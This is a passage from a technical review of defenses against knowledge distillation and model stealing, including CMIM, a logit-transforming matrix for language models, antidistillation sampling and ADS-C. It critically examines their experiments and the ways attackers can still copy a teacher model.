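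These results support the claim that variation helps, but student accuracy does not closely track CMI. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.15, the CMI of the ResNet-56 teacher rose from 0.160 to 0.443, but its student improved by only 0.22 points. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.25 left CMI almost unchanged and lost most of that gain. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 whose training stopped early had a higher CMI than the specially trained one (0.996 against 0.865), yet its student was slightly less accurate (71.25% against 71.54%). Ye and colleagues attribute this to the early-stopped teacher predicting the true classes less well.

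The experiments also don't establish a CMI low enough to be safe. An ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had a CMI of only 0.0085 at $T = 1$, but distillation from it raised a VGG-8 student's accuracy by 3.45 points, from 70.36% to 73.81%. Increasing the teacher's CMI more than twelvefold added only 0.78 points more.

### Whether low CMI is sufficient or necessary

Even a CMI of zero does not guarantee that a teacher is undistillable, because its average output for each class can still help a student. If a teacher assigns every cat image a probability of 0.05 for dog and 0.001 for ship, its outputs do not vary within the class, but unlike uniformly smoothed labels, they still show that cats resemble dogs more than ships.

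One attack in Ye and colleagues' 2025 experiments tests this. It averages the teacher's outputs over all images with the same label and uses that average as the target for each of them, so the targets have zero CMI by construction. Against teachers with defenses other than CMIM, the resulting students still beat label smoothing in 12 of 38 pairings. Most of the margins were under 0.4 points and could be chance, but the largest was 0.87, for a nasty teacher on TinyImageNet. This may be why Ye and colleagues want each cluster to collapse close to the correct hard label, where its center would reveal little about other classes.

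Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, challenge the claim that students need variation at all. They measured the spread of each class by the squared distance of its outputs from their mean, and found that label smoothing reduced it. Students of the smoothed teachers still did as well as the others or better, and the teacher's accuracy mattered more than its spread. They argue that smoothing mostly erases information a student hardly needs, such as how much a given poodle resembles a fish, while it moves similar classes such as toy and miniature poodles further apart. However, they distilled only at $T = 1$, where the smallest probabilities have little influence, so their results don't rule out that a student trained at a higher temperature would do worse without the lost information.

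The measured CMI also depends on the choice of images. Müller and colleagues saw a label-smoothed class on CIFAR-100 form a very tight cluster on the training images but spread out on new ones. An owner who measures CMI only on the training set could therefore underestimate how much information an attacker would get by using new images.

Low CMI is not necessary for resisting distillation either. Consider a teacher that returns only its top class and is right about 80% of cats, calling the other 20% dogs. Its CMI for cats is 0.50 nats, hundreds of times the CMI in the two-photograph example, even though it outputs no soft labels. The variation in its outputs comes entirely from its mistakes, and a company that already has the true labels would learn little from those.

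CMI measures how much the outputs vary with the image, whether or not a student can use the variation. Suppose the owner of the three-class teacher uses a secret calculation on the pixels, rather than resemblance, to decide whether dog or fox gets 0.008. CMI is still 0.0019 if the two outcomes are equally common, but a student learns nothing about dogs or foxes from the difference.

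## Training a classifier to minimize conditional mutual information

An owner can reduce CMI by adding it to the classifier's training loss. Yang and colleagues did this in 2023 to make classifiers more accurate. Their loss added two terms to the cross-entropy, one that lowers CMI and one that pushes the outputs of different classes apart. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 72.40% to 73.66%. However, it controlled CMI only at $T = 1$, and someone training a student can choose another temperature.

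Ye and colleagues turned the idea into a defense, CMIM. They dropped the term that separates the classes and extended the CMI term to a range of temperatures.

### The objective

CMIM works with the power $\alpha = 1/T$ to which a student's trainer raises the returned probabilities. Training minimizes

$$\text{average of } H(y, p(x)) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\alpha}\, I(X;\hat Y^{\alpha}\,|\,Y)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $\hat Y^{\alpha}$ is a label drawn from the transformed probabilities, and the maximum is taken over all powers from 0 to a limit $\beta$. A limit of 1 covers every temperature from 1 upward, and a limit of 2 adds temperatures down to 0.5, which sharpen the output. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Ye and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and kept the value that gave the lowest CMI without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

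The symbol $\alpha$ stands for a list of powers, one per class, because an attacker can use a different power for each class. Suppose the CMI of cats is 0.030 at power 0.25 and 0.010 at power 0.75, the values for ships are reversed, and both classes have a CMI of 0.020 at power 0.5. With a shared power, the average is 0.020 at all three settings. An attacker who uses 0.25 for cats and 0.75 for ships gets an average of 0.030, which a defense that checked only shared powers would miss.

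Separate powers also simplify the calculation. The maximum splits into one maximum per class, each weighted by how common the class is:

$$\lambda \sum_y P(y)\, \max_{\alpha_y}\, I(X;\hat Y^{\alpha_y}\,|\,Y=y)$$

The penalty applies to the peak CMI and omits the factor $T^2$, which gives high temperatures extra weight in the distillation loss. Lowering the peak will usually also lower CMI at high temperatures, since both depend on the same differences between logits, but the penalty does not target those temperatures specifically.

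### A softer maximum

A maximum is awkward to train against. Its gradient comes only from the power at the peak, and the training program would have to find that peak again for every class after every update. CMIM instead calculates the CMI of a class at $N$ different powers and combines the results into a soft maximum:

$$\frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,\omega I_i}\right]$$

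Here $I_i$ is the CMI at the $i$-th power, and the largest CMI dominates the sum when $\omega$ is large. Ye and colleagues prove that the continuous version, which replaces the sum with an integral over all powers, approaches the true maximum as $\omega$ goes to infinity.

At a finite $\omega$, the soft maximum can fall short of the largest value by up to $\ln N/\omega$. With $N = 25$ and $\omega = 25$, that is 0.13 nats, a large error when the CMI values are small. The table shows the result for the two cats' CMI at powers 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and for values 100 times larger.

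| CMI at three powers | Average | Soft maximum, ω = 25 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0019, 0.0067, 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0067 |
| 0.19, 0.67, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

With the small values, the soft maximum is almost the same as the average. Real classifiers fall in both ranges. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a CMI of 0.0085 on the CIFAR-100 training images, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.815 for a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation images. CMIM therefore probably penalizes something close to the average CMI over all powers on CIFAR-100, and something closer to the peak on ImageNet.

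### Helper distributions

CMI compares each output with the mean output of its class, and that mean changes whenever the network's weights change. Calculating the mean exactly would require running every training image through the network after each update. Using only the current batch would not work either, because a batch of 128 images from 100 classes contains, on average, only one or two images of each class. When a class has only one image in the batch, that image's output is the class mean, so its divergence from the mean is zero.

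Ye and colleagues solve this with a device from the 2023 method. For every class and every power, the program stores a helper distribution $Q$ that stands in for the mean output $s$. The substitution is safe because of an identity that holds for any $Q$:

$$\text{average of } D(p\,\|\,Q) \;=\; \text{average of } D(p\,\|\,s) \;+\; D(s\,\|\,Q)$$

The first term on the right is the CMI of the class. The second is never negative and is zero only when $Q$ equals the mean, so any other helper gives a value that is too high. For the two cats at $T = 1$, the true mean of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) gives 0.0019, while a helper of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives 0.0050.

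CMI is thus the minimum of the left side over all choices of $Q$. The exponential and the logarithm in the soft maximum both preserve order, so this minimization can move outside them, and the task becomes a single minimization over the network's weights and the helpers. The best helpers for fixed weights are the class means, and fixing the helpers allows each image's loss to be calculated separately.

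### The algorithm

Training alternates between the helpers and the weights:

1. Initialize the network's weights and the helper distributions.
2. At the start of each pass through the training set, draw $N$ random powers between 0 and $\beta$.
3. Before each weight update, take a small random sample of training images from every class and run them through the network. Raise the outputs to each of the $N$ powers, rescale them to sum to one, and average them within each class. These averages are the new helpers.
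4. Hold the helpers fixed. Take the next ordinary batch, calculate the cross-entropy and the soft maximum, and adjust the weights by one step of gradient descent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every batch, then return to step 2 for the next pass.

The extra samples in step 3 make training somewhat slower. In the 2023 method, Yang and colleagues used eight images per class and smoothed the helpers with a slow running average. With 25 powers and 100 classes, the program stores 2,500 helpers of 100 probabilities each, which takes very little memory.

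Without random sampling, the alternation would always converge, because neither step can raise the loss. But Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it might converge to a suboptimal solution.

### How much the settings matter

Ye and colleagues varied $\beta$, $N$ and $\omega$ on CIFAR-100, with a VGG-16 teacher and a ShuffleNetV2 student. The student's accuracy dropped clearly once $\beta$ reached 1, the value at which the range first includes the teacher's unmodified probabilities. They suggest that large values may destabilize training or penalize CMI too heavily. The owner wants a worse student, but only if the teacher doesn't get worse too. The ablations report only the student's accuracy, so they cannot show whether the teacher also got worse.

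Student accuracy also fell steadily as $N$ rose. Ye and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of powers is enough, but the steady fall seems to favor a larger number, especially since they report that $N$ does not affect training time.

The results for $\omega$, with $\beta = 2$ and $N = 25$, are the most informative because they include exact figures.

| ω | Student accuracy (%) | Points above or below the label-smoothing student |
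|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.65 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 72.67 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 72.55 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 72.56 | −0.09 |
| 15 | 72.55 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 72.52 | −0.13 |
| 25 | 72.53 | −0.12 |
| 30 | 72.52 | −0.13 |
| 40 and above | Training failed | – |

The failures at $\omega = 40$ and above occurred because the exponentials became too large for the computer to store. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this happens when the exponent passes about 88, so at $\omega = 40$ a divergence of 2.2 nats would be enough. A standard remedy is to subtract the largest exponent first and add it back after taking the logarithm. This leaves the result unchanged, so the failure comes from the program rather than the objective.

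For $\omega$ below 40, the results in the table differ by at most 0.15 percentage points. These differences could easily be chance, since a label-smoothing student of the same architecture varied by 0.18 points between runs. The data hardly support Ye and colleagues' view that the minimum at 20 and 30 shows these values approximate an infinite $\omega$ well. A simpler explanation is that $\omega$ makes little difference because the soft maximum is close to an average when CMI is small.

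The margins in the table are also narrow. The label-smoothing student scored 72.65%. By the definition that Ye and colleagues adopt, the teacher trained with $\omega = 2$ is distillable because its student scored 0.02 points more, while the teacher trained with $\omega = 5$ resisted this method because its student scored 0.10 points less. The baseline also had an advantage, because Ye and colleagues tried 13 strengths of label smoothing, from 0.01 to 0.9, and selected one that gave a higher accuracy than all the knockoff students. A slightly weaker baseline would have made the teacher trained with $\omega = 5$ count as distillable too.

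Every teacher in the table was trained with a CMI penalty, so these results do not show that the penalty as a whole has no effect. The ablations do not vary $\lambda$. Measuring the penalty's effect would require training teachers with different values of $\lambda$, including zero, and several students for each value.

### CMI curves of the defended teachers

Ye and colleagues also measured CMI directly, plotting it against the power for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 teachers trained on CIFAR-100 with different defenses. CMIM had the lowest peak for both networks, so the training does achieve its immediate aim of lowering CMI.

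They use these curves to explain why students could still learn from teachers with the older defenses. A nasty or label-smoothed teacher may have low CMI at one power but much higher CMI than the CMIM teacher at another. A trainer who finds that second power gets outputs that vary more within each class, and can use this variation to train a student that outperforms one trained with label smoothing alone.

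The explanation is plausible, but the paper's attacks do not test it well. Most of them used a fixed power, 0.25 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and 1 on ImageNet. Some attacks succeeded against the older defenses without any search for the most informative power. None of the listed attacks has the student's trainer pick a separate power for each class, although that threat was the reason for introducing class-specific powers. The closest is Markov knowledge distillation, which learns its own transformation of the teacher's outputs.

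The curves also don't show whether a student can use the variation. A nasty teacher's outputs vary widely within a class, yet some students trained on them perform very poorly.

Ye and colleagues also compared the outputs of ResNet-50 teachers visually. They chose three classes, kept only those three probabilities for each image, rescaled them to sum to one, and plotted the results inside a triangle whose corners represent complete certainty. The CMIM teacher's outputs formed tight groups near the corners, while those of the label-smoothed and nasty teachers were more spread out. However, according to the paper, they raised the probabilities to the power of 4 for these plots, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. This pushes outputs toward the corners, turning (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.976, 0.012, 0.012), for example. Plots at temperatures of 1 or more would be more relevant, because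 students usually learn at those temperatures, where small differences are easier to see.

### What remains unproved

Ye and colleagues state that their evidence is mainly experimental and that a formal proof of undistillability remains an open problem. They do prove that the soft maximum approaches the true maximum, but that result is about the training loss, not the students.

A proof would have to establish at least two limits. The first is on CMI for new images, because training lowers CMI on the training images but an attacker can query the teacher with others. The second is on how much a teacher with small but nonzero CMI can improve any student. No such result is known for neural networks. In 2024 experiments by Ye and colleagues, large increases in a teacher's CMI sometimes improved its students very little, which suggests that CMI and student improvement are only loosely related.

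The other limitation they name is the extra computation. For future work, they propose applying a similar penalty to the network's internal features instead of its output probabilities, and extending the method to language models.

### A matrix for the outputs of language models

A different group has since developed a defense for language models based on CMI. Fang and colleagues start from a finished model and leave its weights alone. They train a matrix $M$ that transforms the logits $z$ before anyone sees them:

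$$z' = Mz$$

The matrix needs a row and a column for every token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, that makes 10 billion numbers. Fang and colleagues therefore write the matrix as $M = E + AB$, where $E$ is the identity matrix, $A$ has only 32 columns and $B$ has only 32 rows. This adds about 0.1% to the model's size. $B$ is zero at the start of training, so $M$ equals $E$ and leaves the logits unchanged.

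#### What the theorem guarantees

Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix cannot increase the logits' CMI, and describe such transformations as universally beneficial. The theorem is correct for their version of CMI, which uses the whole vector of logits. However, an invertible matrix leaves the CMI unchanged, because each transformed vector corresponds to only one original vector, and most matrices of the form $E + AB$ are invertible.

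The theorem does not hold for the random-draw version that CMIM minimizes. A matrix that halves every logit has the same effect as setting the temperature to 2, which raised the CMI of the two cats from 0.0019 to 0.0067. So any protection must come from how the matrix is trained.

#### The training objective

Fang and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate CMI for a language model directly, because both the input texts and the logits have too many dimensions. They use a surrogate student instead, a smaller model that they distill during training to see what the logits would teach. The loss is

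$$L = H(y, \text{softmax}(z')) + \lambda \cos(g, g')$$

The cross-entropy keeps the correct next token likely. In the second term, $g$ is the gradient that the original logits would produce in the surrogate student, and $g'$ is the one that the transformed logits produce. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Fang and colleagues compare only the gradients of the surrogate's second-to-last layer to save computation.

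In a training run with a Llama model, the cosine stayed near 1 for about 300 steps and then fell to around −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees. After that, the transformed logits on average pushed the surrogate slightly away from where the original logits would have taken it. Both terms are necessary. Without the cross-entropy, the teacher's accuracy collapsed. A larger $\lambda$ or wider matrices $A$ and $B$ weakened the teacher as well as the students.

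In practice, this loss resembles CMIM less than their shared theory suggests. It misdirects the student, as the nasty teacher does, and does not measure how tightly the outputs cluster. It most closely resembles maximizing angular deviation (MAD), an older defense that alters an image classifier's probabilities to turn a surrogate's gradient away from its original direction. Against MAD, Ye and colleagues found an attack that beat label smoothing in all four pairings they tried, though by at most 0.21 points. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the gradient term reduces the information in the logits.

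#### Results

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as teachers. The largest effect was on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student. When the student was distilled with a method called AlphaNet, its accuracy fell from 62.93% with the original logits to 50.95% with the transformed ones. Training on the correct answers alone gave 58.83%, so distilling from the defended teacher was worse than using no teacher.

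But AlphaNet was the worst of four methods against this defense. With standard distillation, the same student reached 58.53%. The table gives each student's best GSM8K result across the four methods, in percent.

| Student | Correct answers only | Original teacher | Defended teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 68.39 | 74.07 | 71.65 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 58.83 | 63.76 | 58.53 |
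| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 36.54 | 41.24 | 37.68 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 46.85 | 48.14 | 42.91 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 25.40 | 25.78 | 23.58 |

The defense lowered the best result in every row. An attacker who also has the correct answers can ignore the teacher when it hurts the student, so the real loss for the 1.5-billion-parameter student is about five points, from 63.76% to 58.83%, rather than twelve. The largest student still gained more than three points from the defended teacher, so the defense failed for that student by the scratch standard.

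The matrix works best against the surrogate student it was trained on. Averaged over all methods on GSM8K, it lowered surrogate students' accuracy by 8.79 points and other students' by 4.52. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the other students lost 5.55 points on average, while the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. Honest users would therefore lose more than half as much accuracy as people copying the model.

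#### How the setting differs

CMIM builds the protection into the network's weights during training, so stealing the weights doesn't remove it. A thief who had the weights of Fang and colleagues' model could leave out the matrix. However, an owner can add the matrix to an existing model, which is a great advantage when retraining would cost millions. *Distillation Traps and Guards* takes a middle approach. It starts with a finished language model but changes its weights through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for differing from a stand-in student.

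The attackers also differ. Fang and colleagues assume that the student sees the teacher's logits for the whole vocabulary and uses the same tokenizer. The student also trains on correct answers, and by default the answers and the teacher's outputs get equal weight. Fang and colleagues tuned the distillation settings on the original teacher and reused them against the defended one. A real attacker would look for new settings, or might ignore the logits and train on the defended teacher's text, which Fang and colleagues describe as fluent and mostly still correct.

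## Corrupting the lesser probabilities while keeping the prediction

CMIM protects a classifier by changing how it is trained. ADS-C, which Ullah and Khojasteh presented in July 2026, instead alters each output just before the customer receives it, without changing the weights. It raises the probabilities that would harm a student most, but never enough to change the top class, so accuracy stays the same.

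### Finding the harmful probabilities

The method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to let a language model show its written reasoning without helping others to train on it. At each step, it makes the model more likely to choose tokens that would harm a student's training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it cut a student's accuracy from 52% to as little as 40%, while the teacher's fell by about four points from 72%. When sampling at a higher temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, the student stayed near 52%.

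The owner does not know what the attacker's student looks like, so the method needs a stand-in, which in ADS-C is a small network called the proxy that the owner trains and keeps hidden. The owner measures the proxy's average KL divergence from the teacher on held-out images and computes the gradient $g$ of this divergence with respect to the proxy's weights $\theta$. Moving $\theta$ a small step along $g$ makes the proxy match the teacher less closely.

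Suppose the proxy took one training step that raised the probability of class $y$ on image $x$. Its weights would move along the gradient of $\log p_y(x)$. For a small step, the effect on the held-out divergence is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients:

$$\langle g,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_y(x)\rangle$$

Computing this directly would require a separate gradient for every class on every query. But the same inner product is also the rate at which $\log p_y(x)$ changes when the weights move along $g$. The owner can estimate that rate with two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly along $g$ and the other slightly against it:

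$$\Delta_y(x) = \frac{\log p_y(x;\,\theta+\varepsilon g) - \log p_y(x;\,\theta-\varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The first copy is a little worse than the proxy, and the second is a little better. The penalty $\Delta_y$ is therefore positive for classes that the worse copy rates higher than the better copy does, and a student that learns to favor those classes becomes more like the worse copy. The owner makes the copies once, and each query then requires two extra runs through a small network.

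The defense adds the penalty to the teacher's log-probabilities, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$\hat p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\log p(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\big)$$

The table applies this to the cat photograph, with invented penalties. The last four columns give probabilities in percent.

| Class | Penalty | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 83.7 | 10.6 |
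| Dog | −2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Truck | 6 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| Ship | 8 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 11.3 | 78.6 |

At a strength of 1, a student would learn that this cat looks like a ship, but a strength of 1.5 would give the customer the wrong prediction.

The penalties that Ullah and Khojasteh measured follow a similar pattern. They average close to zero for the teacher's top class and are largest for classes far down its ranking. On 98% of CIFAR-100 images and 63% of CIFAR-10 images, the class with the largest penalty was outside the teacher's top five.

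### Why a single strength fails

When Ullah and Khojasteh applied the method at the same strength to every image, it first did nothing and then harmed the teacher more than the student. One might have expected it to work better on classifiers than on language models, because a classifier's student receives the whole altered vector, while a language model's student sees only the token the teacher chose.

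The method had little effect at low strengths because the teachers were so confident. On CIFAR-10, the wrong classes together typically got less than a millionth of the probability, so even a fiftyfold increase in their share would barely change the student's loss. Up to a strength of about 0.2, the student's and teacher's accuracies each changed by at most one or two points on both CIFAR datasets.

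The harm to the teacher depends on the margin, the gap between the logits of the top class and the runner-up. Margins vary widely within a dataset.

| Dataset | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Images with a margin below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% |

The penalty does not account for these margins. Its largest push against the top class was almost unrelated to the margin, with rank correlations of 0.12 on CIFAR-100 and 0.18 on CIFAR-10. A strength that barely changes a confident output can therefore change the predicted class when the margin is small. At a strength of 0.5, the defense changed the top class on 26.1% of CIFAR-100 images and 14.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The teacher lost more accuracy than its student on both datasets, 12.2 points versus 5.9 on CIFAR-100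 and 11.3 versus 9.6 on CIFAR-10. At a strength of 3, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 7.2% for the teacher and 4.2% for its student.

Changing a prediction hurts the teacher's accuracy more than the student's. If "cat" falls from 51% to 49% and "dog" rises from 49% to 51%, an honest customer gets a wrong answer, but the student's target hardly changes. Ullah and Khojasteh estimated that changed predictions accounted for all of the teacher's 12.2-point loss but only 3.1 of the student's 5.9 points. They attributed the other 2.8 points to changes below the top class, which did not reduce the teacher's accuracy.

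### Raising the temperature instead

Flattening confident outputs gives the owner more probability to corrupt, but it can also help the attacker. In Ullah and Khojasteh's tests on CIFAR-100, outputs at $T = 4$ with no penalty raised the student's accuracy by 4.7 points because they exposed the resemblances between classes. The gain on TinyImageNet was 1.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the student lost 1.0 point at $T = 4$ and 6.5 at $T = 12$, apparently because there were few useful resemblances to expose.

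The 4.7-point gain also shows a weakness in the paper's attacker, who trains at $T = 1$ on whatever the teacher returns. An attacker could have obtained the same targets by flattening the undefended outputs with the power transform. A CIFAR-100 student trained on those targets would have reached about 52%, compared with the 47.34% that the undefended student scored.

Raising the temperature makes the penalty do more harm to both the student and the teacher. On CIFAR-100, a strength of 0.2 lowered the student's accuracy by 1.1 points at $T = 1$ and by 17.8 at $T = 4$, in each case relative to a student trained on the same outputs without the penalty. Dividing the logits by 4 divides every margin by 4, so a strength of 0.2 at $T = 4$ changes as many predictions as 0.8 does at $T = 1$. From this rule alone, Ullah and Khojasteh predicted that the teacher would lose 26.9 points, and it lost 25.1.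 The trade-off between harm to the student and harm to the teacher was equally poor at every temperature they tried.

### A limit for each image

ADS-C keeps the penalty but chooses a separate strength for each image. Let $t$ be the top class, and for every rival class $j$ let

$$\text{gap}_j = z_t - z_j, \qquad c_j = \Delta_j - \Delta_t$$

The closing rate $c_j$ measures how fast the rival gains on the top class as the strength rises. With a small safety floor $m$, the largest allowed strength is

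$$\lambda_{\max}(x) = \min_{j:\,c_j>0} \frac{\text{gap}_j - m}{c_j}$$

ADS-C uses this value or the requested strength $\lambda$, whichever is smaller. If the formula gives a negative number, it uses zero.

Suppose the owner requests a strength of 0.5, the floor is 0.05, and the closest rival gains at a rate of 6. An image with a margin of 3.0 gets

$$\frac{3.0-0.05}{6} \approx 0.49$$

and one with a margin of 0.7 gets

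$$\frac{0.7-0.05}{6} \approx 0.11$$

Both images keep their top class by 0.05. At the full 0.5, the first would have ended in a tie and the second would have changed its top class. For an image with a margin of 10, the formula gives a limit of 1.66, so that image receives the full 0.5.

The proof that the top class survives is short. Softmax preserves differences between scores, so the defended gap is

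$$\log \hat p_t - \log \hat p_j = \text{gap}_j - \lambda(x)\,c_j$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the strength actually used. If $c_j$ is zero or negative, the rival is not gaining and the gap cannot shrink. If $c_j$ is positive and $\lambda(x)$ is above zero, the limit ensures that $\lambda(x)\,c_j \le \text{gap}_j - m$, which leaves a gap of at least $m$. If $\lambda(x)$ is zero, nothing changes. The top class therefore stays ahead of every rival, provided it was not tied to begin with.

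The guarantee holds for any input, including images unlike anything in the training data. The limit is also no stricter than the guarantee requires. For the cat image at a requested strength of 1.5, ship is the closest competing class, and ADS-C reduces the strength to 9.95/8, or about 1.24. The customer then receives probabilities of 46.0% for cat, 43.7% for ship and 9.9% for truck.

Ullah and Khojasteh describe ADS-C as, to their knowledge, the first defense of its kind for classifiers with no loss of accuracy at all. Earlier defenses had also kept the top class while corrupting the other probabilities. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) adds a layer that does this, with the aim of giving a copier nothing beyond the final label. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) introduced the MAD defense, including a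 version called MAD-argmax that must leave the top class unchanged. ADS-C adds the penalty from antidistillation sampling and a simple formula for how much of that penalty can be applied to each image.

### How much the students lost

The table gives accuracies in percent at a requested strength of 3, averaged over three runs.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with or without ADS-C | 71.23 | 92.70 | 80.07 |
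| Student, no defense | 47.34 | 81.44 | 47.84 |
| Student, ADS-C | 29.95 | 51.80 | 34.51 |
| Student, hard labels only | 47.01 | 81.55 | – |

The students lost 17.4, 29.6 and 13.3 points of accuracy, while the teachers lost none. Without the limit, the owner would have had to give up 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points of the teacher's accuracy to do the same damage. The students also agreed with their teachers less often. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced agreement from 83% of images to 52%.

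A lot depends on the strength. At a requested strength of 1, the TinyImageNet student lost only 2.7 points.

The students were weak even before the defense was applied. The undefended CIFAR-10 student reached 81.44% accuracy, while a residual network of the same depth reached 92.37% in Yilmaz and Keles's tests when trained from scratch. Ullah and Khojasteh trained their students for 50 passes without the usual random crops and flips, which an attacker could add without sending more queries. The proxy also had the same architecture as the student in every experiment, which probably favors the defense. For language models, Savani and colleagues found that a proxy from a different model family still worked, but the ADS-C results do not show how much protection would be lost with a mismatched proxy.

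### Discarding the soft labels

The obvious way to attack ADS-C is to keep only the top class, which the defense guarantees is the teacher's own. Ullah and Khojasteh found that a student trained on these hard labels scored 17.1 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points higher on CIFAR-10 than one trained on the defended soft labels. They conclude, correctly, that ADS-C reverses the incentive to distill from probabilities, but an attacker who switches to hard labels still ends up within about 0.3 points of a student of the undefended teacher on both datasets.

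Orekondy and colleagues had seen the same thing with MAD-argmax. It lowered students' accuracy by at least 20% on every dataset they tried, but on CIFAR-10 a student trained on the top class alone recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The version of MAD that can change the top class still left that student about nine points below its accuracy without the defense.

However, discarding the soft labels sometimes lowers the student's accuracy more than this. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained students on 50,000 images from outside the teacher's dataset. They used ImageNet pictures to copy a classifier of 200 bird species (CUB200) and one of 256 kinds of object (Caltech256), and TinyImageNet pictures to copy the CIFAR classifiers. The table shows student accuracy in percent.

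| Teacher's dataset | Undefended soft labels | Hard labels | Hard labels averaged over altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 71.28 | 49.10 | 53.33 |
| Caltech256 | 83.00 | 72.47 | 75.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96 | 55.54 | 61.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32 | 83.51 | 86.16 |

The bird classifier's student lost 22 points without soft labels. A photograph of a sofa fits none of the 200 bird classes, so its top class is close to arbitrary, but the full probability vector still contains a good deal of information about how the classifier responds to shapes and colors. Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker instead used the teacher's own training images, where the top class is nearly always right and the teacher is most confident.

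For the last column, the attacker queried several randomly shifted or rotated copies of each image and averaged the answers. If a classifier labels seven copies "cat" and three "dog", the average is a soft label of 70% cat and 30% dog, even though each answer was a hard label. Averaging recovered between a fifth and seven-tenths of the loss. ADS-C could not prevent this, because it would still return the teacher's own top class for every copy.

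The size of the loss varies with the setup. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.2%, while Tang and colleagues found 3.8 points. The results differ possibly because Tang and colleagues also trained their teachers on unrelated images, a technique meant to make a classifier less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Such a teacher's soft labels would contain more information than its top class alone.

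ADS-C deprives an attacker who switches to hard labels of only the advantage that soft labels would have given. That advantage was almost zero in Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR experiments. It would have been about five points on CIFAR-100 if the attacker had known to flatten the undefended outputs, and perhaps much more for a specialized classifier that outsiders query with unrelated pictures. These figures assume that the attacker cannot work out the true probabilities from the corrupted ones. Ullah and Khojasteh consider that difficult because it requires estimating a hidden gradient, but they leave a formal analysis to future work.

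An owner could remove the same advantage by returning only the top class, which needs no proxy and leaves no corrupted probabilities to undo. Compared with that, ADS-C mainly harms people who train on the probabilities without checking them, because their copies turn out much worse than if they had used hard labels. It also preserves the format that customers' software expects, but it would mislead customers who rely on the probabilities too.

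### Loosening the guarantee

Ullah and Khojasteh also measured how much accuracy the teacher loses when it gives some wrong answers to harm the hard-label student. They applied the limit to a random 90% of images and used the full strength of 3 on the other 10%. On CIFAR-100, the teacher lost 6.4 points, a tenth of what it loses with no limit, and the hard-label student fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, the teacher lost 7.9 points and the student fell from 81.6% to 73.1%. The teacher therefore loses roughly one point for every point the student loses, which is little better than offering the public a worse classifier. When the limit applied to fewer images, the teacher lost more for each point the student lost.

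The random choice is fixed for each image, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query.

A second variation penalizes every image with a strength of at least 0.05. Without this minimum, an image whose margin is below the floor receives no penalty, so an attacker who knows the defense can recognize it by its near-tie and trust its probabilities completely. Only about 0.4% of images had escaped the penalty. Adding the minimum left almost no images unpenalized, but it lowered the teacher's accuracy by 0.30 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and made no measurable difference to the students.

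Ullah and Khojasteh also tried concentrating the corruption on images the teacher was unsure about, applying it at full strength to those with the smallest margins. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the teacher's accuracy by 6.0 points but the soft-label student's only from 29.95% to 29.15%. They had described such images as carrying the most information about how classes resemble each other, but the result suggests that corrupting ordinary, confident outputs matters more.

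### Teachers that are less confident

All these results come from overconfident teachers. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that this is the realistic case, because overconfidence follows from a model's quality and companies deploy good models. As evidence, they cite their TinyImageNet teacher, which was pretrained on ImageNet and was more confident than the CIFAR-100 teacher despite having twice as many classes.

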